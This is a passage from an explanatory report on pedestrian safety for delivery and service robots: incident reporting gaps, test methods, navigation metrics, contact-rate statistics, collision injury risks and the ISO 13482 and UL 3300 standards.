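Arizona law requires an agent who actively monitors each robot and can take physical control of it. Companies must also carry at least $100,000 in insurance per robot, according to a lawyer interviewed by KYMA. Avride says its robots in Jersey City don't need continuous oversight. New Jersey has no uniform rules for these robots, and NJDOT BPRC lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps.

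No US federal agency appears to collect these reports. The Consumer Product Safety Commission referred the Inquirer to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which replied that a slow sidewalk robot isn't a motor vehicle under its law and referred the matter to state and local authorities. Companies can also influence the record early. 404 Media found that Starship had campus police contact the company immediately after any incident so that Starship could "lead" the investigation.

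### Why wrong forecasts may go unrecorded

Accidents reach the news when someone goes to the hospital or a vehicle is involved, so news coverage overrepresents red-light errors. Most wrong forecasts of pedestrians would end with the robot braking or the person stepping aside, which nobody reports. The scarcity of reported accidents caused by wrong forecasts is therefore weak evidence that forecasts are good enough. Robots may just drive slowly enough for people to make up for the errors.

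That protection shrinks as robots get faster. Avride's robots can drive at 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s. At that speed, the brakes in the earlier example need 1.7 meters instead of 33 centimeters. Avride says its Philadelphia robot weighs 150 pounds, which gives it about 170 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with 10 for the heavier robot in Stratton's trial. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, a collision with a service robot at 3.1 m/s gave a child a 50 percent risk of serious chest injury.

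The public accounts also don't reveal which pedestrian model these robots used, or whether they used one, so they aren't evidence for or against learned prediction. After each contact, a company could release the robot's last ten seconds of detections, forecasts and commands, and state whether a person was steering. In the Jersey City case, those records would show whether the robot had detected Shannon and where it predicted he would be.

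## How safety is tested and what the tests can prove

Public records don't give an accident rate, so evidence that a robot is safe has to come from tests. These range from replaying recorded pedestrian movements on a computer to letting a fleet work unsupervised in public. More realistic tests can reveal more kinds of failure, but they cost more, are harder to repeat and bring more people close to a machine that may not be ready.

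### Five kinds of test

The easiest test to run puts the planner in the place of one pedestrian in a recording, as in Trautman and Patel's ETH runs. The real person got through, so at least one safe path exists, and a planner that can't find one has a weakness. But the recorded people never react to the robot, so the test can't reveal problems caused by their reactions, such as someone stopping in surprise. Mavrogiannis and colleagues add that recordings rarely contain collisions, and that scoring a robot by its distance from the recorded path penalizes other paths that are just as good.

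In a closed-loop test, simulated people can react to the robot while it reacts to them. A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including some too dangerous for volunteers, such as a child running in front of the robot. It is good at exposing programming errors, deadlocks and planners that fail in any crowd. It can't reveal failures that depend on behavior its programmers left out.

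Mavrogiannis and colleagues showed that a robot's test results depend heavily on how the simulated people move. They placed robots among 5 to 49 simulated people, with 100 random starting arrangements for each crowd size. When the people followed ORCA, a robot with no sensors reached its goal sooner than a robot that used ORCA, because everyone else avoided it. When the people followed social forces, the same robot collided in more than 70 percent of cases. Testing in only one of these simulators would have given a misleading picture of the robot's safety. They suggest mixing several kinds of walker and making some of them inattentive, like people using phones.

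Laboratory studies add real people, sensors and delays. Researchers can compare several planners fairly by having the same volunteers walk past each one in random order, and can ask them how each encounter felt. But volunteers know they are in a study, and few of them run, trip or block the robot. Tests with developers can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) describes several robots that had a good record of avoiding their developers but then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

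In a supervised field trial, the robot moves among the public while an operator stands ready to stop it. These trials reveal behavior that nobody thought to simulate, such as a cafeteria customer repeatedly moving to stay in front of the robot. But they can't show how an encounter would have ended without the operator. The cafeteria trial instead counted emergency stops, which depend on the operator's judgment as well as the robot's behavior. Field trials are also often short. RHINO ran for 47 hours, and a later trial in a shopping mall lasted four hours.

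Only unsupervised service exposes a robot to every season, to worn parts and to people who have passed it many times. Francis and colleagues expect people to tolerate riskier driving from a familiar robot, so the robot's behavior and people's responses may both change over time. Service can also reveal failures too rare to appear in any trial, such as a misread traffic light. But a company can't tell from service whether a different planner would have done better unless it assigns planners to its robots at random. Outsiders learn only what the company publishes.

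### What researchers measure

The collision rate is the number of contacts divided by the number of runs or, better, by the number of people the robot met. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal. A paper should give both, because a run in which the robot bumps into someone can still count as a success.

Contacts are rare, so researchers also use measures that change from one run to the next. The simplest is the minimum distance, the closest the robot came to anyone:

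$$
d_{\min} = \min_{i,t}\ \lVert p_R(t) - p_i(t) \rVert
$$

Here *p_R* is the robot's position and *p_i* is the position of person *i*. Some researchers measure the distance between centers and others between surfaces. If the robot and the person are each half a meter wide, the two measurements differ by half a meter, which is more than the difference between most planners.

Intrusion into personal space is the share of the robot's path on which someone is closer than a chosen threshold. Francis and colleagues give 0.5 meters as a common threshold, while Jafari and colleagues used 1.2 meters. A robot that passes everyone at 0.8 meters would intrude on every pass under the 1.2-meter threshold but never under the 0.5-meter one. Both groups call this measure "space compliance", although a higher value means more intrusion.

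Time to collision is how long the robot and a person have until they touch if neither changes speed or direction. It is infinite for two walkers who will just miss each other, even if they pass at high speed. Jafari's group therefore use a projected version, which divides the distance by the speed at which the two approach each other along the line between them:

$$
t_c = \frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{d \cdot v}
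$$

where *d* points from the person to the robot and *v* is the person's velocity relative to the robot. Suppose the two pass each other on parallel lines a distance *L* apart, with a combined speed *V*. The projected time falls as they approach, reaches its minimum of 2*L*/*V* when they are still *L* apart along the direction of travel, and then rises again. If they pass one meter apart at a combined 2 m/s, the minimum is one second.

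Delay to pedestrians is the average extra time that people need because the robot is there:

$$
D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(T_i^{\text{robot}} - T_i^{\text{no robot}}\right)
$$

This requires a second set of walks without the robot, which may be why few papers report it.

Researchers measure discomfort with questionnaires, usually on a scale of five to nine points. Many regard these ratings as the best measure of social behavior, but the ratings depend on who answers. According to Francis and colleagues, companies have found that newcomers and robot researchers rate the same behavior differently. Even researchers and the staff who spend the most time with the robots disagree.

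### The same two robots in opposite order

In a hallway study by Jafari and colleagues, pedestrians gave ratings from 1 to 5 and preferred a remote-controlled robot, which its operator drove at a fixed 1.4 m/s. But one measurement from the same runs favored a robot that steered itself using a version of the social force model based on time to collision.

| Measure | Steered itself | Remote-controlled | Better |
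|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum projected time to collision | 0.94 s | 0.71 s | Steered itself |
| Minimum distance | 0.99 m | 0.95 m | About equal |
| Comfort, middle half of ratings | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Remote-controlled |
| Smoothness, median rating | 4 | 5 | Remote-controlled |

For a passing distance of 0.95 meters and a person walking at 1.34 m/s, the formula above gives the remote-controlled robot in the first row a minimum time to collision of 2 × 0.95 / 2.74, or 0.69 seconds, which is close to the measured value. The other robot passed at about the same distance but slowed down, so its time was longer. Slowing down gives a person more time to react, but some people in the group's next experiment interpreted a robot nearly stopping in front of them as hesitation. Time to collision therefore favors the robot that slowed down, while comfort favors the remote-controlled one, so a paper that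 reported only one of these measures would give an incomplete comparison.

### Testing a robot that predicts

That next experiment asked whether adding a forecast to such a robot makes people safer. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot Using a Predictive Social Force Model*, compared four controllers. One was an ordinary social force model, with repulsion based on distance. In another, the repulsion depended on projected time to collision. The remaining two were predictive versions of these, which assumed that the person and the robot would keep their current velocities and averaged the repulsion over the next two seconds:

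$$
f^{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T_h}\int_0^{T_h} f(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad T_h = 2\ \text{s}
$$

Ten students each walked toward the robot 20 times, five times per controller, in a corridor 3.2 meters wide. The robot could drive at up to 2 m/s. The researchers asked the students to react as they would to a bicycle on a sidewalk, so that student and robot would both act to avoid a collision.

Basing the repulsion on time to collision clearly raised the minimum time to collision and made the robot slow down earlier. It also made the path curve more sharply. With the researchers' settings, this repulsion grows about 150-fold when the time to collision drops by one second, while the distance-based repulsion only triples as the distance shrinks from three meters to one. This steep growth probably explains why the robot nearly stopped at times.

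Forecasts added little. They barely changed the time to collision. They raised the robot's average speed near people with the distance-based controller but lowered it with the other controller. They made no significant difference to people's ratings on any of the four questions. Some participants found the predictive versions smoother, but this could be due to chance.

A forecast may have had little to add, because time to collision already assumes that both parties keep their velocities. The test also included only one pedestrian at a time, approaching head-on, which is the easiest case to predict. The 50 ratings per controller came from only ten participants, who gave five each. All were young men from a mechanical engineering department who trusted robots. The results agree with the larger trial by Stratton's group, but they can't show how a learned predictor would affect a robot moving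 among several people who turn and stop.

### What most papers report

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Only 53 compared their algorithm numerically with someone else's, and 15 gave no numbers on navigation performance. The most common measures were success, travel time, collisions and path length. Nearly half of the papers had no social measure, such as distance to people. The review lists 33 measures, and only one, the angle by which people turn away from their goals, is in the category of pedestrian obstruction.

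The 53 papers most often compared new planners with ORCA, the dynamic window approach, the social force model and early learned policies such as CADRL and SARL. CrowdNav was the only baseline created since 2020. Twenty of the papers did not explain their choice of baselines. A new planner can therefore look advanced by outperforming methods that are years old.

Of the 26 papers that claimed their algorithm outperformed others, 22 used at most two measures or compared it with at most two other algorithms. Three made claims that their own evidence did not support. Sixteen papers surveyed people in person, but only six of those also asked about a competing algorithm. The review searched only one database, so it may have missed better practice elsewhere.

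Having many measures doesn't solve the problem if researchers choose among them after the experiment. If two equally good planners each have an even chance of winning on any one measure, a given planner will win on at least one of five unrelated measures 97 percent of the time. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main measure in advance.

The guidelines by Francis and colleagues, which grew out of a 2022 symposium, address several of these weaknesses. They recommend reporting as many standard measures as is feasible, stating every threshold, and giving distributions as well as averages. A robot that always passes at 1 meter has the same average as one that passes at 1.1 meters nine times and at 10 centimeters the tenth time, but only the second is likely to hit someone. The guidelines also recommend using simulation to filter out bad planners before robot trials, then using validated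 questionnaires to assess the social behavior of those that remain.

### How many encounters it takes

A record with no contacts shows less than it seems to. If the chance of contact in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one for which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

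$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

With 300 runs and no contacts, the true rate is therefore probably below 1 percent, but it could be close to that. Showing that a robot touches fewer than one in 10,000 people it meets takes about 30,000 encounters without contact. Each contact raises the number:

| Contacts seen | Highest plausible rate after 300 runs | Encounters needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
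|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 47,000 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 92,000 |

The last row corresponds to the robot that used an error margin in the simulations by Febbraro's group. Jafari and colleagues had no collisions in 320 hallway runs with their two controllers, which puts the collision rate below about 0.9 percent. That figure is optimistic because the runs involved only 32 people.

Research trials can't reach 30,000 encounters at their usual pace. The cafeteria trial completed 488 runs in about three months and would have needed 15 years. A robot in a station that passes 100 people an hour would need 300 hours, so a company could reach 30,000 within weeks. But a robot that meets 500 people a day and touches one in 10,000 would still touch someone about every 20 days. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million encounters.

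The calculation assumes that future encounters resemble past ones. Suppose one encounter in 5,000 involves a child running toward the robot. Among 30,000 encounters there would be about six such children, and if the robot touched none of them, that would show only that it hits fewer than 39 percent of such children. A low overall contact rate can therefore hide a very high one in the cases that matter most. Strictly speaking, the count must also restart after every software update, because the earlier encounters tested the old version.

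Near misses are more frequent than contacts, so measuring their rate takes fewer test runs. However, they predict contacts only if both have the same causes. A robot that often passes close to people because it tracks them precisely may be safer than one that keeps its distance but sometimes fails to detect someone.

### How bad a contact would be

A test that counts contacts treats a brushed sleeve like a broken leg. The harm depends on how fast the robot and person are moving toward each other, on their masses, and on where the robot hits. If the two move together after the impact, the person's speed changes suddenly by

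$$
\Delta v = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_P}\; v_{\text{rel}}
$$

where *m_R* and *m_P* are the masses of the robot and the person and *v*_rel is their closing speed. This table gives the change as a share of the closing speed:

| Robot mass | Adult of 70 kg | Child of 20 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 25 kg | 26% | 56% |
| 70 kg | 50% | 78% |
| 230 kg | 77% | 92% |

A 70 kg robot that hits a standing child at 2 m/s throws the child forward at about 1.6 m/s, compared with 1 m/s for an adult.

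Injury risk also depends on height, since a bumper that reaches an adult's shin may reach a child's chest. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s. For the child, the risk of serious injury was 50 percent for the chest, 20 percent for the neck and 14 percent for the head. For the adult, the main risk was a broken shinbone, at 33 percent. Both were also at risk of severe head injuries from falling to the ground, which a test of the first impact alone would miss.

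The researchers found that keeping the closing speed below 1.5 m/s would reduce the risk of impact injury to less than 5 percent. A robot approaching someone standing still can meet this limit by driving slower than 1.5 m/s. But if the person is walking toward it at 1.34 m/s, the robot must stay below 0.16 m/s. When people walk into the robot, its shape, padding and ability to stop early matter more than a speed limit. The 1.5 m/s limit comes from tests with one robot and two dummies, so other designs would need their own tests.

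### Standards and the law

The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a second edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. The testing company Intertek refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in its notice for a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition may have been published since.

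The new edition covers service robots in homes and businesses but excludes industrial and medical ones. It sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and for functional safety, meaning that functions such as emergency braking must work reliably even when a part fails. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for carrying people. If the final text doesn't either, the standard won't cover the passenger in an autonomous airport wheelchair.

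In the European Union, these robots count as machinery. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), lists the draft standard under the 2006 Machinery Directive and Regulation 2023/1230, which is due to replace the directive in January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks and declare that the machine meets the legal requirements. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. ISS marks such standards as harmonized, but it had not marked the draft.

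Intertek names UL 3300 as a comparable standard in the United States. Federal rules for cars don't cover slow sidewalk robots, so the remaining rules come mostly from states and cities.

No standard for these robots appears to test pedestrian prediction itself. ISO's description of the new edition doesn't mention forecasts. Intertek's summary comes closest, listing navigation, collision avoidance and the influence of AI on safety among its topics. Leaving forecasts out is reasonable if a separate braking function keeps people safe even when the forecast is wrong, because the standard can then test the brakes and leave the forecast to the manufacturer. It is not reasonable if the robot needs the forecast to brake in time, as it may at 2 m/s on a crowded sidewalk. A useful test for such a robot would count how often people end up closer to it than the forecast allowed, with a difference greater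 than the braking distance.

### Common benchmarks or field trials

Researchers disagree about where the field should put its effort. Some want everyone to run the same scenarios, use the same measures and compare against the same competing methods. Mavrogiannis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should at least define the robot's task, the type of robot, the number and role of the people, the setting, the measures and the competing methods. Shared tests brought rapid progress in computer vision, and without them robot results are hard to compare. Jafari and colleagues, for instance, had to compare their 100 percent success rate in a hallway with another group's 91 percent from a simulation.

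A benchmark lets engineers repeat the same test after every software update, which isn't possible in a field trial because the crowd is different each time. It also keeps early versions away from the public, who shouldn't be exposed to an untested planner.

The strongest form of the opposing view is that only field trials count as evidence of safety. Francis and colleagues report supporters' arguments that field trials uncover rare behavior, show more reliably how people perceive the robot, and can produce large amounts of data. Familiar tests can miss problems, as when visitors collided with a robot that had never hit its developers. Researchers also optimize for benchmarks. Pedestrian predictors have improved by centimeters on ETH/UCY for years, but robots benefited little in the trials with people.

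Supporters of laboratory tests reply that a well-designed scenario can be realistic too, and that field trials are expensive and suit only planners that are already reliable. The disagreement is about whether a planner's ranking in a benchmark predicts its ranking among the public. The blind robot suggests it may not, since it did well in one simulator and terribly in another. Benchmarks are therefore better at rejecting bad planners than at certifying good ones, and any claim about the contact rate in public has to be tested in encounters with the public. But field trials alone can't keep up with software that changes every few weeks if each version needs 30,000 encounters.

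Francis and colleagues propose a way to connect laboratory tests with field trials. They describe scenarios on short "cards" that are precise enough for researchers to stage in a laboratory but loose enough to find in the logs of a working robot. One card describes a robot and a person who approach head-on with enough room to pass. Researchers could rank several planners on such scenarios in the laboratory, then rank the same planners in public and compare the results. If the rankings agreed across many scenarios, companies could use the laboratory test to check each update and keep field trials for major changes.
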